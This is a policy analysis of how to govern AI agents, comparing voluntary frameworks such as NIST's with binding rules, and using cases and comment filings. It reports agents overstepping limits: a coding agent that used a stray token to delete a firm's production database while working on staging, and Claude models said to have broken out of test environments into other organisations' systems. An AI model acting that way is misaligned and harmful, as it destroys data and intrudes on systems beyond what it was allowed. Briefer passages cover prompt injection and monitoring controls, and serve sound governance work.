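# Voluntary Outcome-Based Frameworks and Prescriptive Rules for Governing AI Agents

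## What the two approaches are, and how they differ

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools and permissions, with limited human supervision. Companies already use agents to write software and run business tasks, and governments have to decide how to manage the risks. Most of the argument is between two approaches. In the first, a public body publishes a voluntary framework, which lists desired outcomes and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. No law requires anyone to use it. In the second, the law sets prescriptive rules, which require people to take or avoid specific actions or to use specific controls. A third proposal would require organisations to write their own safety plans and then hold them to those plans.

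Much of this debate in the United States has taken place through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance and does not regulate. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited public comment in January. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, and that established cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the filings, lists nine industry associations that asked for voluntary guidance.

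### Why permission to act creates the risk

NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. It limited its questions to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and left out chatbots that do not act on their own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a language model chooses which actions to take, how many, and in what order while the task is running. This matters for regulation because an engineer can read a conventional script before it runs, but nobody has a list of an agent's actions in advance. A step that is harmless by itself may also be harmful after another one. For example, an agent that emails a supplier is probably doing its job, but somebody should check the email if the agent opened the payroll file just before sending it.

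A chatbot's mistakes usually have outside effects only when a person acts on them, for example by running a bad command it wrote. TechNet (2026), an association of technology executives that answered NIST's request, says that in an attack, a malicious output from an older system mostly misleads a user, while in an agent the same output can become an action, by a path that is shorter, faster and often harder to see. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads and the agent treats them as orders.

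An AI agent can also cause losses without being attacked. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The losses were small because the agent controlled so little, but it could charge the bad prices it chose, whereas a chatbot with equally poor judgement could only have recommended them.

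*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for what an agent controls, meaning the tools and permissions people have given it and the systems it can communicate with. In practice, this space can be wider than anyone intended. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent from the company Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm with customers in the car-rental business. The agent had been working on a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, but it deleted the live database on which the business depends.

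The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud company, whose account of the incident Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to send a delete command to Railway's programming interface, and the deletion ran immediately. The same deletion through the dashboard that people use would have waited 48 hours. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database; it did so as a step toward fixing something unrelated. Railway recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the programming interface.

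The command was well formed and carried a valid token, so a filter on the agent's language would have had little to catch. The failure was one of least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) concludes from risks of this kind that controls belong at the point where an agent is about to do something irreversible, not in its reasoning or planning. That conclusion leaves open whether the law should require such controls.

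### Three questions inside one argument

TechNet asked NIST for "risk-based, performance-defining guidelines rather than prescriptive mandates". This wording combines at least three choices into one: whether a requirement is binding, whether it specifies the means (what to do) or the ends (what to achieve), and who fills in the details it leaves open.

Whether a rule is binding and whether it specifies outcomes or methods are separate questions. A legal limit on factory emissions is binding but lets engineers choose how to meet it. A voluntary guide can prescribe methods in detail, down to the number of days between password changes. The same set of outcomes can also be voluntary in one setting and legally required in another. In version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security outcomes, NIST (2024) notes that organisations may adopt the framework voluntarily and that governments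 may also mandate it.

Confusing whether a framework is binding with whether it is flexible leads to bad inferences. TechNet's main precedent for guidelines is aviation, where regulators moved from restrictive, one-size-fits-all waivers to rules that scale with operational risk. If TechNet's account is right, this is evidence that flexible law can work, but it has no bearing on whether voluntary guidance does. TechNet was writing to an agency that issues guidance, so it could hardly have asked for a statute. But in the same filing it also urges policymakers in general to avoid "overly rigid or premature mandates", and for that broader advice, the difference between rigid and flexible mandates matters a good deal.

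The difference that gets the least attention is who fills in the details. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models, while a voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on how to meet them. Voluntary frameworks go further through self-tailoring, in which each organisation chooses which outcomes apply to it, to what level, and how to reach them. The organisation therefore has discretion over the goal as well as the method, whereas a company under an emissions limit can choose only the method.

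### The four types of binding requirement

The clearest account of whether to regulate means or ends comes from outside AI. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported on safety regulation in hazardous industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The chapter that sets out the committee's scheme, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, defines a regulation as "a binding command, not a voluntary guideline", so the scheme excludes voluntary frameworks.

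The committee classifies binding commands by what they require and by how much of a problem they address. A command may require a means, such as fitting a certain valve, or an end, such as keeping pollution under a limit. It may address one contributor to a problem (the "micro" level) or the whole problem (the "macro" level). At the micro level, US car regulators issue separate standards for lighting, braking and the protection of occupants, each aimed at one cause of deaths and injuries on the road. At the macro level, they set an average fuel economy for a manufacturer's whole fleet and let the manufacturer decide on weight, engines and aerodynamics. Together, the two distinctions give four types, shown here with the committee's terms in brackets and examples from its chapter.

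| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One contributor to the problem** | Prescriptive rule (micro-means): install a particular type of valve | Performance standard (micro-ends): keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| **The whole problem** | Management duty (macro-means): establish and carry out a safety management programme | General duty (macro-ends): keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

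A performance standard is a binding requirement to reach a measured result, with the choice of method left open. A management duty is a binding requirement to assess one's own risks, write a plan to manage them and follow it. A general duty is a broad legal obligation to avoid harm, which courts and agencies usually enforce through liability after harm has occurred.

The report's closing chapter, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, finds that people use "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently, and often in a way that confuses and misleads, so the committee coined its own terms. "Performance-based" causes the most confusion because some professionals use it to mean a measured limit, while others use it to mean a requirement to run a safety management programme, which contains no measured result. The committee suspects that people confuse the two because both give a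 firm flexibility. Yet a management duty is prescriptive in the everyday sense, because the firm must carry out the analysis and write the plan, and may not substitute something else.

The words also carry approval and disapproval. The committee observes that "prescriptive" often has a negative connotation and "performance-based" can have a positive one, and the debate about agents supports this. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned NIST against "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches". "Outcome-based" is even more ambiguous, and two people could agree that agent policy should be outcome-based while having opposite policies in mind. The committee's rough classification of common labels groups the term with general duties and liability, which impose legal consequences after harm occurs. In the debate about agents, it more often describes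 voluntary guidance, which imposes none.

The type of a requirement does not determine how much freedom it gives. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation by a member of the committee, cautions that a rule requiring a result is no more flexible than one requiring a method if only one method can achieve that result.

### One requirement, written five ways

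Suppose a company gives a coding agent write access to its production database, so that the agent can add, change and delete customers' records. A drafter could try any of five ways to prevent a harm like the one PocketOS suffered.

A prescriptive rule might read: "No token within an agent's reach may permit the deletion of production data, and every deletion must pass through a 48-hour holding period." The regulator has decided in advance which controls are enough. An inspector can check for them in an afternoon by listing the tokens on the machines where the agent runs, then deleting some dummy data to see whether it enters the holding period. A company without the controls is in breach even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If the company has the controls and the agent still destroys the records by overwriting them with nonsense, the company has complied, and closing the gap is the regulator's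 responsibility. The rule also depends on precise wording. If it covered only a "token issued to an agent", it would have missed the PocketOS case, because the token was on the machine but nobody had issued it to the agent.

A performance standard would replace the tokens and the holding period with numerical limits, such as "In 10,000 test runs on a copy of the database, the agent may make no more than one unauthorised destructive change, and the company must be able to restore lost data within an hour." The regulator still decides what is enough by setting the numbers and designing the test, but the company chooses how to meet them. The inspector reruns the test, or audits the company's run of it, and times a restoration drill. An agent that fails the test stays out of production. A failure in production is harder to judge. One unauthorised deletion does not show that the true rate is above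 one in 10,000, so the company may have met that limit and been unlucky. Taking two days to restore the data, however, would clearly breach the standard. Coglianese's caution also applies, because if the only way to pass the test is to take away the agent's power to delete, the company is in effect back under the prescriptive rule.

A management duty leaves most of the decisions to the company: "Before giving an agent write access, a company must assess what the agent could destroy, write a plan to prevent and repair the damage, follow the plan, and revise it whenever the model or its tools change." An inspector starts with the company's documents but should also check their substance, such as whether the assessment considered stray access tokens and whether the access settings match the plan. Investigators check the same things after a deletion, and a company that faithfully followed a poor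 plan may have a decent defence unless the law also sets a standard for plans. Some versions of the duty give the final decision to the regulator, which must approve a safety case before work begins. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use.

The drafter could model a general duty on the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which obliges employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The version for agents might read, "A company must keep its customers' data free from recognised hazards that its agents create." A court or an agency would decide only afterwards whether the company had done enough. The company would probably dispute whether the hazard was recognised, though that became harder for defendants after April 2026. An inspector who visits before any incident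 has no list of controls to check and can only look for dangers that the industry already knows about. After a failure the company owes a penalty or damages, but a small start-up that has wiped out its customers' records may be unable to pay. The National Academies note that firms may underestimate their liability because they do not expect an incident, and that bankruptcy limits what they can lose.

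NIST has already written the voluntary version. Outcome PR.AA-05 in its framework is that access permissions follow a policy and incorporate least privilege, and that the organisation manages, enforces and reviews them. The company decides whether to adopt the outcome, how far to take it and whether its agent's token counts as a permission worth reviewing. No government inspector checks unless another law provides for it, although a customer or an internal auditor might ask to see the access policy and the date of its last review. If the agent then deletes the database, the framework imposes no penalty, though the company may face consequences under contracts or other laws, or lose customers. The company may revise its list of outcomes afterwards, but the framework doesn't require it to.

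All five versions are addressed to the company that runs the agent, but the real case involved other companies too. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic made the model, and Railway held the data and issued the token. It was up to Railway to add the delay that would have prevented an instant loss, and it did so within days, apparently without any legal order. This supports the view that firms fix such problems voluntarily once they see them. However, the fix came only after the deletion, even though Railway had already built the same safeguard into its dashboard.

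### Two meanings of "outcome"

The performance standard and the NIST framework both use the word "outcome", but in different senses. In the performance standard, an outcome is a measured result, such as one destructive change in 10,000 runs or an hour to restore, while in the NIST framework it is a description of a state of affairs. For example, the outcome under "Detect" is "Possible cybersecurity attacks and compromises are found and analyzed." This doesn't specify what share of attacks is found, how soon or by whom, and an organisation can decide these details for itself or leave them unspecified.

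Most voluntary frameworks use "outcome" in the second sense, to mean a described state. One good reason is that the same description can fit a hospital and a software start-up equally well, and NIST wanted outcomes that were neutral between sectors, countries and technologies. Another is that measured results for agents are scarce, and TechNet itself calls evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas in agent security.

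TechNet's filing uses both senses without distinguishing them. Its examples of security objectives include least-privilege access and the "auditability" of an agent's actions, which are states. A page later, its "measurable outcomes" include the time it takes to detect anomalous behaviour, which is a result. By the National Academies' distinction, least-privilege access is arguably closer to a means than an end, because it describes the company's controls, while people ultimately care whether the data survives. A company can manage its permissions correctly and still lose the database, or neglect them for years and keep it by luck.

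The argument for outcome-based regulation assumes that outcomes are stated as measurable targets. TechNet expects developers who face performance targets to "test, measure, and demonstrate" that their systems meet them, whereas a checklist would only lead them to tick boxes. That is plausible when there is a target, but an outcome such as "permissions are managed" gives a developer nothing to measure against until someone sets a number. Under a voluntary framework, only the organisation whose permissions are being managed can set it.

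## The case for voluntary, outcome-based frameworks

Supporters of voluntary guidance think organisations should often set their own targets, because they know their systems and the harm a failure would cause. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework gives them a procedure for setting them. NIST wrote the framework for security in general, but the procedure works the same way for AI agents.

### How an organisation uses the NIST framework

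Version 2.0 groups its outcomes under six functions. Govern covers policy and responsibilities, Identify covers understanding one's systems and their risks, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover cover finding an attack, containing it and restoring what it damaged. The functions are divided into 22 categories and 106 individual outcomes, most of them a sentence long. Companies that want instructions can use NIST's examples of how to reach each outcome and its cross-references to detailed controls in other documents, but they don't have to follow any of these.

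An organisation first chooses a scope, which may be the whole business or a single system. It then writes a current profile of the outcomes it achieves now and how well it achieves them, and a target profile of the outcomes it wants. It compares the two, ranks the gaps, writes an action plan, carries it out and updates the profiles. PocketOS might have written these rows before it lost its database.

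| Outcome | Current profile | Target profile | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of software and services (ID.AM-02) | Nobody has listed the agents in use | A list of every agent, its owner and its tools | Survey the developers |
| Manage access permissions by least privilege (PR.AA-05) | The agent can read a token for the whole account | The agent can reach only the test environment | Issue narrow tokens and search for stray ones |
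| Create, protect and test backups (PR.DS-11) | Backups exist, but nobody has tried to restore one | Restoration within an hour | Run a drill every quarter |
| Monitor software and its running environment (DE.CM-09) | Logs record logins only | An alert for every deletion by an agent | Extend the logs |

A performance standard would contain a number like the hour in the third row, but here the company chose the number itself and could have chosen a week. The company also chooses one of four tiers to describe how rigorously it manages risk overall. The tiers run from Partial, where staff deal with risks as they come up, through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive, where the organisation keeps changing its practices based on what it learns.

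The people filling in the table know the system, so if they do the exercise honestly, they can find dangers that no regulator has thought of. But the exercise depends heavily on the first step. A company that believed its agent worked only in the test environment might well have left the production database out of scope, and the stray token would then never have been listed in the table.

### Extending the guidance to agents

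NIST started applying this method to AI before it asked for comments on agents. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its main security catalogue for a particular use. One overlay is for single agents and another is for several agents working together. In December it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI-specific considerations to the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework.

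In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) requested comments on securing AI agents. Its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists risks from hostile data, tampered models, and models that "may take actions that harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs", for instance by satisfying the letter of a goal in a way nobody wanted. The stated purpose was to inform voluntary guidelines and best practices.

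In February NIST brought the work together under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which covers helping industry to write standards, removing barriers to shared protocols for communication between agents, and researching how to identify agents and test their security. NIST also set a deadline of 2 April for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation. Comments on the January request closed on 9 March, and the summary by Riggs and colleagues is based on them. The summary is a step towards guidance, but a company cannot use it as a list of outcomes for its agents.

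Most respondents wanted NIST to adapt what it already had. The Technology Policy Institute calls this the most common position in the filings, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, among others. The changes may need to be substantial. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The Cybersecurity Framework has a similar problem because its Detect function concerns "attacks and compromises", which arguably excludes cases where an agent uses a valid token to delete a database while trying to be helpful.

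Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, to name the people accountable for it and the points at which a person must approve an action, to test and monitor it, and to inform and train its users. Much of the advice covers specific methods, such as restricting an agent to an approved list of services. This gives a start-up more to act on than an outcome such as "permissions are managed" would. Specific methods fit some uses badly, but this is acceptable in a voluntary framework because organisations may ignore advice that does not suit them.

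### What the filings ask for

More than 930 organisations and individuals answered NIST, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, though the Technology Policy Institute puts the number of substantive comments at just over 80. TechNet makes one of the fullest cases for outcomes over methods. It wants NIST to define baseline security objectives and leave the technical controls to the companies that build and run agents. It gives four examples:

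- preventing agents from using tools without authorisation;
- ensuring least-privilege access;
- keeping agents' actions auditable, so that somebody can later establish what happened;
- enabling effective rollback and incident response.

They are sensible objectives. PocketOS lacked both least privilege and effective rollback. With effective rollback, it could have restored its data without waiting for its cloud provider.

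CCIA takes a similar position, but its wording is less clearly voluntary. It writes that the government "should define what safety outcomes are required" rather than mandate how industry builds and deploys agents. Read literally, this asks for a mandatory performance standard. But the rest of the filing praises voluntary frameworks and warns about new law, which suggests that CCIA did not mean this literally.

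Banks have a different reason for wanting voluntary guidance. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asking for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples that firms can tailor to their own risks. They said it would help firms comply with their legal and regulatory obligations. Regulators can already examine banks' controls, so a voluntary document helps banks meet duties they already have. A software start-up that adopts the same document may have no such regulator, so the banks' experience would be a poor guide to how the start-up will behave.

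The Technology Policy Institute also counts the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, among the bodies urging voluntary guidance. But in its own filing, *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* (2026), the group mostly makes other proposals. It asks NIST to press for clearer antitrust rules, so that competitors can work together on security, and to promote regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test products under a regulator's supervision. Both proposals are compatible with either voluntary guidance or binding rules.

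### Whether mandates age and agents differ too much

TechNet warns that mandates on how to build agents could quickly become outdated and lock in poor security practices. An agent can change without any action by its owner when the supplier updates the model. Developers also connect new tools and rewrite prompts. A certificate issued in March may describe a system that no longer exists in June, so TechNet wants continuous evaluation instead of a single test.

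How quickly a mandate becomes outdated depends on what it requires. If a legislature had required every agent to carry a filter against prompt injection, firms would now be paying for a safeguard that a determined attacker can usually defeat. According to the Technology Policy Institute's survey, two organisations told NIST of attacks that adapt to such defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. A requirement of least privilege would have lasted much longer, since computer scientists set out that principle in the 1970s. TechNet itself recommends access control, authentication, isolation and audit logs, which it says "provide predictable boundaries".

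A rule based on a durable principle can still specify the wrong method. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines over containers for isolating agents. Containers are lighter but share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there may let an agent out. A rule that required isolation would remain valid whichever method was better, but one that required containers might have made the weaker method law. TechNet's premise is therefore persuasive against rules that name a product or an architecture, but much less so against rules that set a boundary. Voluntary documents also go out of date, and a later section takes up the empirical question of how quickly each kind of instrument is updated.

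The argument from variety rests on clear differences between agents and between the actions they take. TechNet contrasts an agent that drafts marketing copy with one that can change production databases or start financial transactions. On human oversight, CCIA argues that companies would lose most of the benefit of using an agent if a person had to approve every action. It would reserve approval for consequential steps, such as financial transfers and system changes, and let agents do routine ones, such as looking up information, without it.

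The variety of agents is a good argument against one rule for all of them. But a legislature could write the distinction into a statute that applied only to agents able to move money or alter production systems, and regulators limit the scope of rules all the time. CCIA even writes that human oversight "must be the fail-safe for consequential or irreversible actions", which is close to a draft clause.

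Drawing the limits would still be harder for agents than for most products, because a series of steps may cause harm even when each step is harmless alone. A rule triggered by listed actions would miss a harmful series that included none of them. BSA, a software association, also said in comments reported by Cybersecurity Dive that agents' movement between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult. A rule for the final, irreversible step therefore looks workable, but a rule for the earlier steps would probably have to leave much to the company's judgement.

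### Whether practice is too young and rules favour incumbents

TechNet calls agents a technology in its infancy and argues that developers are finding many of the best safeguards by deploying systems, attacking them and observing the results. An early mandate could lock in current practices before anyone knows what works best. Other filings support the claim that the technology is young. Several call monitoring essential but immature, and Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, which they compared with what today's agents achieve.

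Immature measurement also weakens TechNet's own proposal, because NIST cannot set a meaningful target for something that nobody can measure reliably. A specific control, such as a limit on what a token permits, may then be easier to check. Immature science is a reason for caution about detailed rules, but it is no particular reason to prefer outcome-based guidance to a short list of basic controls.

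Learning by deployment also works only if people hear about the failures. A company that adopts a voluntary framework may keep its incidents to itself for commercial reasons. TechNet suggests that NIST encourage companies to share anonymised data on how people use agents, and the sandboxes it proposes would produce evidence for policymakers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute identifies a legal obstacle to sharing: the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A 2014 policy statement still reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it defines that information mainly by things like malicious web addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. The institute wants the definition to include patterns of prompt injection. If the institute is right, government will need to take some action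 before companies can learn from each other as supporters of the voluntary approach expect.

The remaining premise is that prescriptive rules can hurt competition, because a rule that specifies one design favours the firms already selling it and compliance costs weigh most on small companies. ACT, an association of app developers, warned against guidance that assumes the resources of a very large cloud company. The Technology Policy Institute names ACT as the only filer to raise this concern directly, but TechNet also worries that schemes for identifying agents could become "pay to play", with fees and proprietary registries that shut out start-ups and open-source projects.

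The institute does not expect large firms to capture the process for now, because the filings come from many parts of the industry and no part is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. It is more concerned about the choice of a standard. Several companies are promoting their own methods of giving agents a verifiable identity. If NIST chose one, every other firm would have to build around it, and the institute thinks this would probably happen whether or not the framework was voluntary. On that view, lock-in is a reason to avoid naming a single design but only a weak reason to avoid binding law, because a binding performance standard would also avoid naming one.

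### How voluntary guidance gains force

Both associations also argue that existing law already addresses many of the issues. CCIA wants new legislation only for "identified, demonstrable policy gaps", and notes that voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law together provide a baseline for agents. It cites a Federal Trade Commission article on how the NIST framework relates to the commission's enforcement of data security. This link to enforcement makes the case for voluntary guidance more credible, but it also means that CCIA's case relies partly on an agency with legal powers.

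The Technology Policy Institute says that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect." It expects a published NIST standard for agents to gain force in three ways.

Negligence law is the most general way for a voluntary framework to gain legal weight. A person harmed by a company's carelessness has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a respected public standard is convenient evidence of what reasonable care looks like. If an agent destroyed a customer's records, the customer's lawyer could cite NIST's outcome on least privilege and ask why the company had ignored it. Some legislatures also reward companies for following such standards. Under a 2018 Ohio statute, a business that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including NIST's, has a defence against certain claims after a data breach.

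Procurement works through contracts. A government department can refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier agrees to meet the standard, and a supplier that agrees and then fails to meet it is in breach of contract. TechNet and CCIA both encourage the government to use its buying power to favour products with security built in, so they evidently accept such pressure. Insurance works more privately. An underwriter may ask about the standard on an application form, then charge more or refuse cover if the answers are unsatisfactory.

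The institute warns that once all this has happened, companies have no practical choice but to conform, and both the standard and any harm it does to competition become permanent. This is a forecast, and the institute offers no figures on how often it comes true. The mechanisms are plausible, but they affect companies unevenly. A start-up with no government customers and no cyber insurance would face only the threat of a lawsuit, which is weak if the company has little money to lose.

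Broad outcomes are harder for a court to apply than numerical requirements, because a company can reply that it managed its agent's permissions in the way it judged appropriate. The company's own profiles might undermine that reply. If its target profile called for tokens with narrow permissions and its current profile showed that the agent had wide ones, the two would help to show that the company knew of the danger. Lawyers may therefore advise clients to write less candid profiles, which would damage the self-assessment that the framework depends on.

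For supporters of voluntary frameworks, hardening answers the complaint that nobody has to comply, but it also removes some of the flexibility they value, without the usual process for making law. NIST expects organisations to tailor its guidance, so a judge or an insurer who later treats it as a minimum turns it into a rule, which it was not written to be. In court, the result resembles a general duty, because the company learns whether it did enough only after the harm.

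### The White House accord of September 2026

The most prominent recent American experiment with voluntary commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. It covers the companies that build the most advanced models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. Some accounts, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the commitments the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

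The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
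2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

The clause on hacking concerns agents most directly. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported test incidents of their own. The accord does not cover the much larger number of businesses, such as PocketOS, that run agents on models they have bought.

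Apart from that clause, the accord has little to do with outcomes. The companies promised to set up a team, an auditor and a committee, which are means. In the National Academies' scheme, the accord resembles a management duty without the legal obligation. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with Europe's rules, under which the same companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover for violations.

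The accord has since become more specific. In early December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Stan lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, where the September reports list xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The companies accepted these dates within about ten weeks of signing. Legislation would probably have taken longer, because Congress was at an impasse over AI and Trump opposed a federal law.

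The accord was drawn up quickly, which left its rules for assessments poorly defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not establish who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, examine a narrow part of them and issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter criteria, but the accord does lack them. The December deadlines do not supply them either, and Stan notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish.

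Supporters regard the accord as a beginning. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation while acknowledging unanswered questions. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, outside pressure comes largely from publicity and the courts. OpenAI already faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. The signatories have publicly promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but hiring a lenient one would fulfil that promise.

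## The case for binding prescriptive rules

Supporters of prescriptive rules want lawmakers, rather than the company, to choose some of an agent's safeguards. This makes sense only if some safeguards are good enough to require of everyone. Engineers have proposed many candidates, although most present them as good design and have not asked for a law.

### Controls the law could require

Many proposals start with credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls the credentials agents get today "the worst kind", because they open many services and work for anyone who copies them. The token in the PocketOS case fits that description. The paper proposes keeping keys in hardware, giving the agent a separate key for each service and having a person sign a statement of what the agent may do. A legal rule could require only that credentials be scoped to what the task needs and that their owner be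 able to revoke them at once. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others made similar recommendations to NIST, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a law requiring agents that take economically significant actions to register under a new legal form, the "A-corp", and present credentials when they transact. Businesses would have to check those credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities, and might share liability if they didn't. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. Registration would help victims find out who is responsible for an agent, but it would not have protected the PocketOS database, because a registered agent can misuse a stray token as easily as an unregistered one.

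Isolation limits what an agent can access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which the core of the operating system confines each agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with a fixed set of files. The agent can reach the network only through a supervisor program outside the sandbox, and if the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent. The design can therefore stop the agent even when the oversight itself fails.

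The supervisor is also a natural place to enforce limits. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, all told NIST that agents need at least one "deterministic" layer of enforcement outside the model. Such a layer is ordinary software that applies the same rule every time. For example, it might block all deletions of production data, whatever reason the agent gives, even if a prompt injection has manipulated the model's output.

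Logs are used after something has gone wrong, but *Mandato* (2026) calls ordinary logs "nearly worthless" in a dispute because people can alter them and nobody signs them. The paper proposes a cryptographic chain in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. But a company that holds all the keys could rebuild the whole chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) says that an auditor should check the chain against keys and a checkpoint held by another party, and compare it with a record that the agent does not write. Even then, the log is only "tamper-evident", the term used in a draft internet standard. No company could prove that it complied with a statute requiring "tamper-proof" logs. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

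### Tests and limits for autonomy

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) argues that regulators should limit agency, which it treats as separate from intelligence. Its measure of agency covers how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking a person, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail.

They propose to measure each of these with a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a language model's internal activity. For example, researchers would train one probe to score persistence while the model works through multi-step tasks, and another to find the direction in which the model's internal numbers move as persistence rises. Software would then shift the numbers along that direction until the score reached a chosen target.

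If agents can be scored, a regulator could require a test before release, as car regulators require crash tests, and set lower maximum scores for agents in sensitive industries. Boddy and Joseph also want to ban anyone from developing or deploying an agent that scores above a set ceiling. Requiring the test would be a prescriptive rule, while the ceiling is closer to a performance standard.

None of this is ready to be written into law. The method extends earlier work that adjusted a chatbot's representation of its user's age or education. Boddy and Joseph only hypothesise that it will work for agency, and they acknowledge that it still needs validation. A low score could also be falsely reassuring, because an agent that gives up easily can still destroy a database with one command if its access token allows it. For now, a cruder limit would be easier to enforce, such as a cap on what an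 agent may spend before a person checks its work.

### China's plan for a mandatory standard

China has started work on a binding standard. The Standardization Administration of China's notice of 27 June, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), orders the drafting of general security requirements for agent applications as one of 29 mandatory standards. The drafters, who include China Mobile and the national computer emergency response centre, have 18 months, which would take them to the end of 2027. The notice does not include the requirements themselves, so the standard could prescribe controls, set measured results or do both.

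The policy behind it is a set of guidelines on agents that three Chinese agencies issued on 8 May, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), sort decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and to apply filing requirements, tests and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation.

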